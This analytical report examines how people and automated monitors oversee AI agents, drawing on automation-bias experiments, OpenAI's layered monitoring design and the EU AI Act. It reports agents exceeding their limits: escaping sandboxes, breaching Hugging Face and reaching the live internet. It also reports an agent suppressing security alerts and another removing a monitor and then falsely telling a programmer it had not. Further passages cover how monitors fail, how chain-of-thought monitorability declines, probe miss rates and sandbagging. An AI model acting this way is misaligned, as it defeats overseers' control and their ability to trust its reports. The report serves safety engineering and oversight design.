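Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, separated the effects of misses from those of false alarms. Thirty-two students tracked a target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew which type of error to expect. In the table, higher sensitivity means that students were better at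 distinguishing failures from normal readings.

| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

When the aids were equally reliable, false alarms hurt performance more than misses did, and students with the false-alarm aid did worse than students with no aid. Students with the false-alarm aid still responded to 93% of correct alarms, but they took four times as long as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They missed a smaller share of real alarms than the engineer in the earlier illustrative calculation, who faced a hundred false alarms a night and overlooked a quarter of the real ones. But more than half of the alarms in the experiment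 were real, while almost none of the engineer's would be.

In one experiment, people were a good backup for a poor aid. Dixon's students, whose aid missed most failures, caught about 95% of the failures it missed, while Skitka's students caught 59%. Dixon's students knew that their aid was poor at detecting failures, so they watched the gauge themselves. Both groups with imperfect aids did worse at tracking because they gave the gauge extra attention. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that people are a weaker backup for a good monitor than for a bad one. Dixon's aid missed 80% of failures and Skitka's missed 6%, a thirteenfold difference, but the share missed by both aid and student was about 4% in Dixon's experiment and 2.4% in Skitka's, less than a twofold difference.

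Professionals can be affected too. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Earlier studies had found that on average the software helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases but increased errors by others, including readers who said they distrusted it.

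Alberdi and colleagues argue that "complacency" is too simple an explanation and suggest several others. Checking the software's false prompts takes time that a reader could have spent searching the rest of the image. A reader who would normally recall a patient with a borderline image may wait for a prompt and decide against recall if none appears. Some readers may also treat a missing prompt as evidence that there is no cancer, which the software's designers never intended. The researchers conclude that engineers should assess the person and the tool as one system.

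### People overseeing AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. Participants had to get the agent's code through automatic checks before handing it over, and they knew the checks covered only basic functionality. For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two.

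A passed check affects people the same way as a monitor that raises no alert. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often looked in the wrong place. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Across all the tasks with hidden defects, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other means. A record that someone reviewed an agent's work is therefore weak evidence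 that the review could have found a defect.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a failed check, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is far from conclusive.

Skill and feedback helped more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. After participants saw their first-round results, the overall fix rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, although practice may explain part of the gain.

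*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that searches the web and records its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The final study tested whether a clearer log helps people judge the agent's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they had an ordinary log with screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant log entries.

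The improved display raised accuracy from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the improved display instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

The display marked requirements as met based on the agent's own account, so an error in that account could put a green tick beside a requirement that had not been met. In the first study, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Better presentation cannot correct a false record, which is a good reason to have a separate program record what an agent does.

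### When a person does improve the result

Some studies show people and AI doing better together than either does alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. An AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority verdict of human raters was right for 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and people handled the 280 it was least sure of, and to 91.3% when the raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had collected.

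Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what they were shown. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than raters working alone on the sentences the AI had misjudged. Those who saw only search results and quotations did no worse on these sentences, and their accuracy on the sentences the AI had judged correctly rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing verdicts, reasoning and confidence together reduced accuracy. The chatbot's sentences date from 2023 and 2024, and people may be able to improve on AI checkers in fewer cases as the checkers get better.

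Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from biased AI advice in a large medical study that Stein describes. Accurate advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased advice with explanations still lowered it by 9.1 points.

Good warnings can help people. In a small user study of an AI system for data analysis, *MUSE* (2026) reports a 90% success rate in the two conditions with warnings and 50% in the condition without them. Users were more likely to act on a warning that came with a practical fix. These results support investing in good monitors, but they do not show that people can compensate when a monitor fails to warn them.

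### How much credit to give the person

The table compares how often people overlooked or failed to fix problems that the automated aid or check had missed. The last column gives that rate as a risk reduction.

| Experiment | Situation | Problems people failed to catch or fix | Reduction in undetected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study | Aid reported 94% of events | 41% | 2.5-fold |
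| Skitka, second study | Same kind of task, alone or in pairs | 31% | 3.2-fold |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Defective code passed the checks | 61% | 1.7-fold |
| Dixon and colleagues | Aid missed 80% of failures, and students knew it was prone to misses | 5% | 20-fold |

Only the students with the very poor aid achieved a tenfold reduction, the minimum for SIL 1. Suppose a company's detector misses 10% of a coding agent's attempts to steal data, and the company assumes that an engineer will catch 90% of the attempts the detector misses. The company would expect to miss 1% of attempts overall. At the failure rates in the first three rows, it would miss 3% to 6%.

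Even these results overstate how much the overnight engineer would catch, because every participant in the experiments was actively working on the task. An engineer who opens the log only when the phone rings will catch nothing that the detector misses, so the company should claim no credit for that engineer as a backup. The company could earn some credit by having someone regularly read a sample of unflagged commands, with harmless simulated thefts planted among them to measure how many the reader finds.

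As with two monitors, the company cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the person and the monitor to estimate how often both will fail, because the same cases tend to be hard for both. Among the sentences the AI was least sure of in Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw none of its output were wrong on 29% of those it judged correctly and 38% of those it misjudged. Skitka's results show that the dependence between the person's errors and the aid's can be much larger when people work with the aid and adjust their attention to it.

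These percentages are too uncertain to use directly in a company's safety calculations. Most of the participants were students or volunteers doing short tasks, and the experimenters chose how often failures occurred. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, real thefts by an agent would be much rarer than the planted failures, and Stein warns that after months of reliable service, reviewers can come to treat an AI tool's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticises the field for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A company therefore has to measure how well its own overseers perform, under conditions as close as possible to their normal work.

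### Knowing whether the monitor is working

An engineer can compensate for a failed monitor only if they know it has failed. FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarm system had failed, and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The students in Dixon's experiment knew that their aid missed failures, and they watched the gauge closely. Skitka's students were warned only in general terms that the aid might fail at some point, which gave them no reason to be more careful at one moment than another. A signal that the monitor has just stopped would give the engineer that reason, although none of these experiments tested such a signal.

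The signal has to be accurate, because a false "working" signal could make people less careful than no signal. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect green ticks contributed to their participants' misplaced confidence. Even with an accurate signal, an engineer who takes over by reading raw commands may miss a lot, as the coding experiment suggests. That strengthens the case for halting the agent automatically whenever its monitor stops.

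## What deployed AI monitors have caught and missed

The people in those experiments worked on short tasks with planted failures. Real alerts about real agents are harder to study, but in 2026 OpenAI published reports on several incidents in which its own models broke their restrictions. OpenAI was reporting on its own monitors, and the reports cover only discovered incidents. They are still useful because they often show which step of the oversight chain failed, and that step was seldom the detector's classification.

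### Four automated layers and a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers and a human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company expects of a model, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report on the post, describes the layers in some detail.

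- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect a given kind of behaviour. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, its use of tools and its chain of thought, which is the working text that a model writes before it answers or acts.
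- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3 handles sensitive workloads. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

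Most of these layers work in series, so a case that the reviewer model dismisses never reaches the investigating agent. If the probes, the reviewer and the investigator each escalated 95% of the real incidents they saw, and their errors were unrelated, only about 86% would get through all three. The later layers mainly remove false alarms. An agent that misbehaves for hours gives each layer many chances to catch it, so the miss rate for a whole incident may be much lower than the rate for one stretch of activity.

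OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample adds little protection, because it would include only about five of every 100 incidents the probes missed. It is more useful for estimating how many incidents the probes miss. Five missed incidents in the sample suggest about 100 overall, provided that the reviewer recognises them. The estimate is less reliable when misses are rare. If the probes missed 20 incidents in total, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them.

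According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's most advanced training runs and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. This is stricter because the probes cannot wrongly filter anything out. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

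With checks exactly 30 minutes apart, an act at a random moment would be reviewed 15 minutes later on average. That is soon enough to interrupt a break-in that unfolds over days, but too late to stop a password file transfer that finishes in under a second.

Layer 3 uses network logs to determine whether to wake someone, so those logs are part of the live safety function and receive the same grade.

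### The July incident and its early signs

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. Their miss rate therefore had no bearing on what happened in July. OpenAI was already using the monitors on many of its advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the earlier monitoring did not cover every workload in which models used tools.

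There were other warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Sign or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The people who later lead the July response do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | OpenAI does not stop the activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Staff repair the affected service and restart the evaluations |
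| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No one at OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion | OpenAI has not yet identified its own role |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations, and makes the connection the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the 27 June alert and says OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The victim announced the break-in three days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs.

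This is a good argument for grading by function. An assessor who examined the chain-of-thought monitor as a piece of software might have found nothing wrong with it, but would have discovered that it was off for these evaluations by asking how OpenAI would learn that a model had escaped during a hacking test. The gap was especially risky because OpenAI had deliberately reduced these models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

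Reducing how often agents attempt something dangerous can help more than improving the monitor. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A SIL 1 safeguard need only cut risk by a factor of ten. The comparison is rough, and a model that behaves more cautiously may also reveal less about its abilities, which the test was meant to measure.

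### Why a replay is weaker evidence than a live alert

OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity with its current monitors running to see whether its expanded monitoring would have helped. In the replay, Business Today reports, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity" before the models reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

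Some benefit is plausible because, even if people had taken two or three hours to stop the agents, more than a day would have remained before the breach of Hugging Face. But the result is much weaker evidence about the next incident.

OpenAI had studied this incident closely before the replay. In August it said it had used its investigation to improve its monitor's ability to recognise the types of behaviour involved. The monitor should therefore do well on a recording of the same incident, but it would not have that advantage with a new kind of incident.

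The replay also can't show how live agents would respond to an intervention. They might behave differently if someone paused one of them or closed a route, and the replay leaves out the people who have to make those decisions. It also has the monitor switched on, although the monitor's absence was one of the main failures in July. Diario TI describes the replay as OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

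One success is weak statistical evidence. If a monitor catches the only incident in a trial, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 95%. The replay is better understood as a regression test, which checks that software still handles a known problem. Such tests need few resources and are worth repeating after every update to the monitor, because an update could remove its ability to detect this kind of escape without anyone noticing.

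### A quick alert and a slow stop

On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run reached the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

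| Step | Approximate time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to alert | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| Alert to human review | 3 minutes | 2% |
| Human review to manual stop | 150 minutes | 89% |

A detector twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved about two and a half hours. The stop is also easier to test than the detector, since a company can trigger it on a harmless run and see whether the run ends.

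OpenAI had adopted a rule in August that should shorten such delays. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because a responder who is undecided will pause the agent. If the September alert was in the most severe group, the stop came about two hours late. A written rule depends on responders knowing when it applies and having a working control, and they need to practise recognising those cases and using the control.

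The incident also shows how much OpenAI was relying on its monitor. The company's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did gain access, and the monitoring detected it. Because the safety case depended on the monitor, it was part of a safety function in IEC 61508's terms.

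OpenAI permanently ended that model's training and paused other work on its most capable models, including training, evaluation and all tool use. The pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune. The company also added blocking controls at two independent layers, similar to the network gate in the coding-agent example.

The two-and-a-half-hour delay did little damage because the agent only sent questions to a chatbot. The same delay during an intrusion into another company could have been much more serious. A company should therefore grade its stop control by the worst event the control may have to end.

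### Agents that changed monitoring software

The next two incidents happened during ordinary programming work. On 3 October, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was doing an internal testing task and had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent took this as a reason to suppress automatic alerts to the security team. The monitor reportedly kept recording.

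The system therefore failed between detecting the problem and alerting the security team. With the alerts suppressed, the day would have seemed uneventful to the team, much as it did to FirstEnergy's operators when their alarm software stalled before the 2003 blackout. The surviving record could help an investigator later, but only if someone had a reason to open it. If the team expected a routine test alert, its absence would reveal the failure, whether an agent, a careless programmer or a network fault had caused it.

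On 6 October OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had disconnected a program from a monitor while moving the program. The agent was trying to match a reference version of the code. It then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling that statement false.

This failure came earlier in the chain, because a monitor receives nothing to examine from a program that no longer includes it. The false statement also affected the human step, since a programmer who asked the agent whether monitoring was still in place would have been falsely reassured. A separate tool therefore has to inspect the finished program.

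OpenAI has clarified that the affected monitors belonged to the software the two agents were working on and were not the ones watching the agents. The incidents are therefore not examples of an agent disabling its own oversight before doing something forbidden. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), however, describes the second agent as removing its own monitor.

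They are troubling because companies use coding agents to build and maintain software, including monitoring equipment. A monitor can pass a demanding review and be removed the next day in a routine edit. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Change control like that of IEC 61508 would require someone other than the agent to approve any edit that touches an alert or a monitor, and would block the launch until a test had shown that the alert still arrived.

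In both cases, the agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and then read routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested that this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* notes that the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

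A locked setting and an independent check work against both clumsiness and intent, so the explanation matters less for choosing a safeguard than for estimating how much protection it gives. Until OpenAI knows which explanation is right, it cannot safely use the formula for random silent failures to make that estimate.

### The breach that a review of past activity found

The September alert came within 15 minutes. By contrast, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian health portal in June 2026, and the company did not find out until 11 August, at least six weeks later, while reviewing past activity.

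By then it was too late for a quick intervention, but without the stored record OpenAI might never have learned of the access or been able to tell the people responsible for the portal. Most established safety schemes would grade such an archive near the bottom, although it is the main means of detecting activity that no monitor examined at the time.

A review can find only what the log contains, and only while the log still exists. A company that deletes its agents' records after 30 days would have lost the June activity before 11 August. Reviews also need a schedule. If a company searches its archive every three months, an incident that live monitoring missed will go unnoticed for about six weeks on average, even if every search finds every incident in the archive.

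Across these incidents, a different part of the chain failed each time.

| Incident | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian portal, June | Records of past activity survived | Nobody found the access for at least six weeks |
| Hugging Face, July | Staff and a security tool noticed early signs | Chain-of-thought monitors were not running, and warnings did not lead to a stop |
| Training run, 20 September | Detection, alert and the start of human review | Automatic stop, then the decision to stop by hand |
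| Suppressed alerts, 3 October | The monitor reportedly kept recording | Alert delivery |
| Removed monitor, 6 October | OpenAI discovered the removal | The program lost its monitor, and the agent misinformed the programmer |

Five incidents are too few to show how often each step fails, and the table leaves out any that OpenAI did not discover. The five incidents do show that a low miss rate for the detector would not have been enough.

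### Measured error rates for probes

Laboratory tests can count misses because the testers know which cases are bad. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, compares work by the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind on activation probes. Both developers first screen everything with probes, which take less compute, and then use a language model to examine what the probes flag. OpenAI later described the same design.

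Both systems screen for users who misuse a model. Anthropic's probes read all the layers of the model's network, cover both the user's request and the model's answer, and screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read a single middle layer, cover only the request, and screen for help with cyberattacks. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method.

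A miss rate of "more than 1%" rules out SIL 2 against those jailbreaks, but it doesn't establish SIL 1, which covers miss rates from 1% to 10%, because the actual rate could be above 10%. These jailbreaks also already existed, so an attacker who wrote new ones for this probe might do better.

Neither paper tests a model that misbehaves without a user prompting it to. Such a model might learn to evade a probe during training if behaviour that the probe misses earns a higher reward. Training changes the internal activity that the probe reads, whereas a user who writes jailbreaks can change only the model's input text.

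Probes for misaligned behaviour have a more uneven record. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post, describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute on models that deliberately underperform in tests. At first, probes trained to detect deception performed well, while a monitor that saw only the model's outward behaviour got worse as tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes also got worse. A miss rate measured on a small model is therefore a poor basis for grading a monitor used on a large one.

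### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal an agent's plan before the agent acts on it, which is an advantage over monitoring actions alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* that chain-of-thought monitoring has been effective at detecting misbehaviour. They warn that it may be fragile, because changes in training methods, data or model size could make a model's written reasoning less informative. They propose a set of tests and a metric for tracking this from one model to the next.

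The closest thing to a miss rate from daily use comes from a monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents in early 2026. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news article, reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the monitor missed nothing. Employees tend to report incidents that are easy to notice, which are probably easier for the monitor to catch too, so both could have missed the harder ones.

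The same system reviewed tens of millions of interactions, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would create a lot of work. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one interaction in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms for every 10 million interactions. If an investigating agent dismissed 99% of them, people would still have 100 to read. The agent could also dismiss a real incident, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate mean little unless a company reports them together and for the whole sequence of layers.

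A monitor can get worse without anyone changing it if the model it watches becomes harder to monitor, as has since happened with GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. Astra scored significantly lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it significantly less confident that it can detect many kinds of misalignment.

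OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A company could therefore have fewer incidents with Astra but catch a smaller share of them.

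A test result therefore applies to a particular monitor paired with the model it watches. Daniels and Tudor warn that a change to the software restarts the count of failure-free trials, and this should apply to a change in either the monitor or the model. The reviewer and the investigating agent both read the chain of thought, so reasoning that has become uninformative could mislead both. Probes could complement them because they use different evidence. But in OpenAI's arrangement, probes mainly select cases for the reviewer, so a probe cannot by itself correct the reviewer's wrong dismissal of a case. Sending the strongest probe signals directly to a person would give the probes a more independent role but cause more false alarms.

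### Comparing the record with SIL 1

Comparing these figures with the SIL scale requires deciding what counts as a failure. The laboratory rates describe detectors, and nobody knows how closely the test cases resemble what future agents will attempt. A SIL, by contrast, covers the whole function, including how engineers built it. In September the detector worked but the function performed badly, at least if its purpose was to end unauthorised internet access within minutes.

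OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access in May, July and September 2026, too often for the one-in-ten limit to apply. The SIL 1 limit for frequent demands is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The June and July incidents alone put OpenAI's oversight as a whole far outside that limit.

That comparison is harsh, because the standard is meant for one function on one installation, while OpenAI runs many agents on many kinds of work. An assessor could fairly set a separate limit for each type of workload. But dividing the activity into smaller units does not reduce the total harm, and a company with many agents needs each of them to fail less often.

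OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's monitoring of developers' agents can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. It advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Nuclear plants likewise don't base any safety claim on a backup instrument alone. However, OpenAI's September safety case relied on monitoring to catch whatever got past the network restrictions.

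On 28 September, eight days after the training incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

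Some parts of the chain, such as an automatic stop, could meet a numerical target sooner than others, such as a detector. Twenty-nine trials without a failure are just enough to support a SIL 1 claim. For the stop, testers could start 29 harmless runs of the kinds it has to end, trigger the stop on each, and count how many keep going. For a detector, they would first have to argue that their simulated attacks resemble what agents will really do, and then repeat the work for each new model.

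## How the EU AI Act treats monitors and logs

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems into risk categories. Its main duties on logging, human oversight and quality management apply to high-risk systems. A monitor comes under those duties if it is high-risk itself or part of a larger high-risk system. The Act sets no failure rate for an automatic stop or a detector.

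An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Those laws deal with products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and critical infrastructure.

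The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules in July 2026. It reworded the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to a separate regime and postponed the high-risk duties.

### The purpose test and the failure test

Article 3(14) now defines a safety component as "a component of a product or of an AI system" that meets at least one of two tests:

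- Under the purpose test, the component "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system". The Omnibus added that a component does this where its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.
- Under the failure test, the component's failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides the system's intended purpose and states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the Omnibus, the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A new Article 6(1a) therefore excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation, quality control and similar tasks. Under Article 6(1b), the exclusion does not apply if the system's failure would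 endanger health and safety.

The purpose test has the same weakness as the British threshold for process alarms, which lets a company avoid SIL 1 by claiming that its alarm provides less protection. A provider has a better chance of staying outside the purpose test if it markets its monitor as a productivity dashboard. The failure test limits this tactic because it depends on what happens when the monitor stops working.

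The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples for both tests. Safety functions include detecting situations that could cause physical harm or worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, and triggering a safe stop. They also include "supervision of another system that performs a safety function", which covers monitors that do not observe the hazard directly. Billing controls and quality-of-service monitoring are not safety functions in themselves. The same monitoring program can therefore have a different legal status when it monitors a lift's brakes than when it measures a website's response time.

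For the failure test, the Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft's list of malfunctions fits monitors well, as it includes false negatives, false positives, loss of availability, performance drift and late outputs.

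A monitor's failure seldom hurts anyone unless what it monitors also fails. The draft partly addresses this by including AI that lets a product remain in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response. But the danger must be more than theoretical, so a provider could argue that a monitor on a very reliable brake does not meet this test. The purpose test is more likely to cover such a monitor.

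Neither test fits the coding agent that steals customer passwords. The draft excludes purely financial loss and reputational harm. Loss of property counts, but the draft does not settle whether a copied file is lost property. The agent is also not part of a product under Annex I, and fixing software bugs is not a use in Annex III. The company that runs it would normally have no high-risk duties for its monitor or its log, however much it depended on them. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which a voluntary code of practice supports.)

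The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to the guidelines as a draft. The draft quotes the old wording of Article 3(14), but its reading of "safety function" is almost the same as the sentence the Omnibus added, so the new wording should not change the examples much.

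### When a product needs third-party assessment

The product route covers a safety component only if EU law requires third-party conformity assessment of the product, in which an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements. EU product laws use standard procedures called modules, labelled A to H. In module A, meant for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer checks its own work. Most of the others involve a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have designated to carry out such checks.

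Some laws let the manufacturer of a riskier product use module A if it follows harmonised standards. These are European standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance once the European Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission treats such products as meeting the third-party condition even if the manufacturer chooses module A and checks its own product. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer can still choose module A when the product contains high-risk AI, provided it also applies standards covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

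An AI monitor can therefore be high-risk without any outside body examining it. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires the assessor to be more independent as the safety integrity level rises.

This condition also makes the classification depend on the kind of product. If one manufacturer puts a monitor in a product that needs outside assessment, and another puts the same monitor in one that does not, only the first monitor is high-risk. This difference is reasonable if the product laws have correctly identified the dangerous products, but less so if a company adds AI to a product that was simple and harmless when legislators wrote the law for it. The Omnibus removes one source of accidental classification by no longer counting outside assessment required only for unrelated risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

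### Critical infrastructure and the cybersecurity exclusion

Annex III also covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes these components more narrowly than Article 3(14) does. They directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The recital's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

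The examples show that a monitor can count as direct protection. An AI program doing the job of FirstEnergy's alarm software might qualify, because the grid could run without it but operators needed it to notice danger. The software FirstEnergy used was a conventional program, so the Act's high-risk rules, which apply only to AI, would not cover it.

Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This is awkward for AI oversight, where safety and security overlap. For example, a water company might let an AI agent adjust its pumps and use a second AI model to detect unauthorised commands. The second model is excluded if its provider describes it only as protection against intruders, but not if the provider also intends it to stop the agent from raising the pressure dangerously, even if the software is identical.

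The European Commission notes that the exclusion for cybersecurity components applies only to critical infrastructure. In a product covered by Annex I, an AI cybersecurity component can still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An intrusion detector in an insulin pump could therefore be high-risk while a similar one at a waterworks is not. The product rule seems better suited to oversight, because an attacker who raises the water pressure does the same damage as a faulty controller.

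### Duties without levels

The Act places duties on a high-risk AI system's provider and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Omnibus amended the article on quality management but left the articles on logging, human oversight and robustness unchanged.

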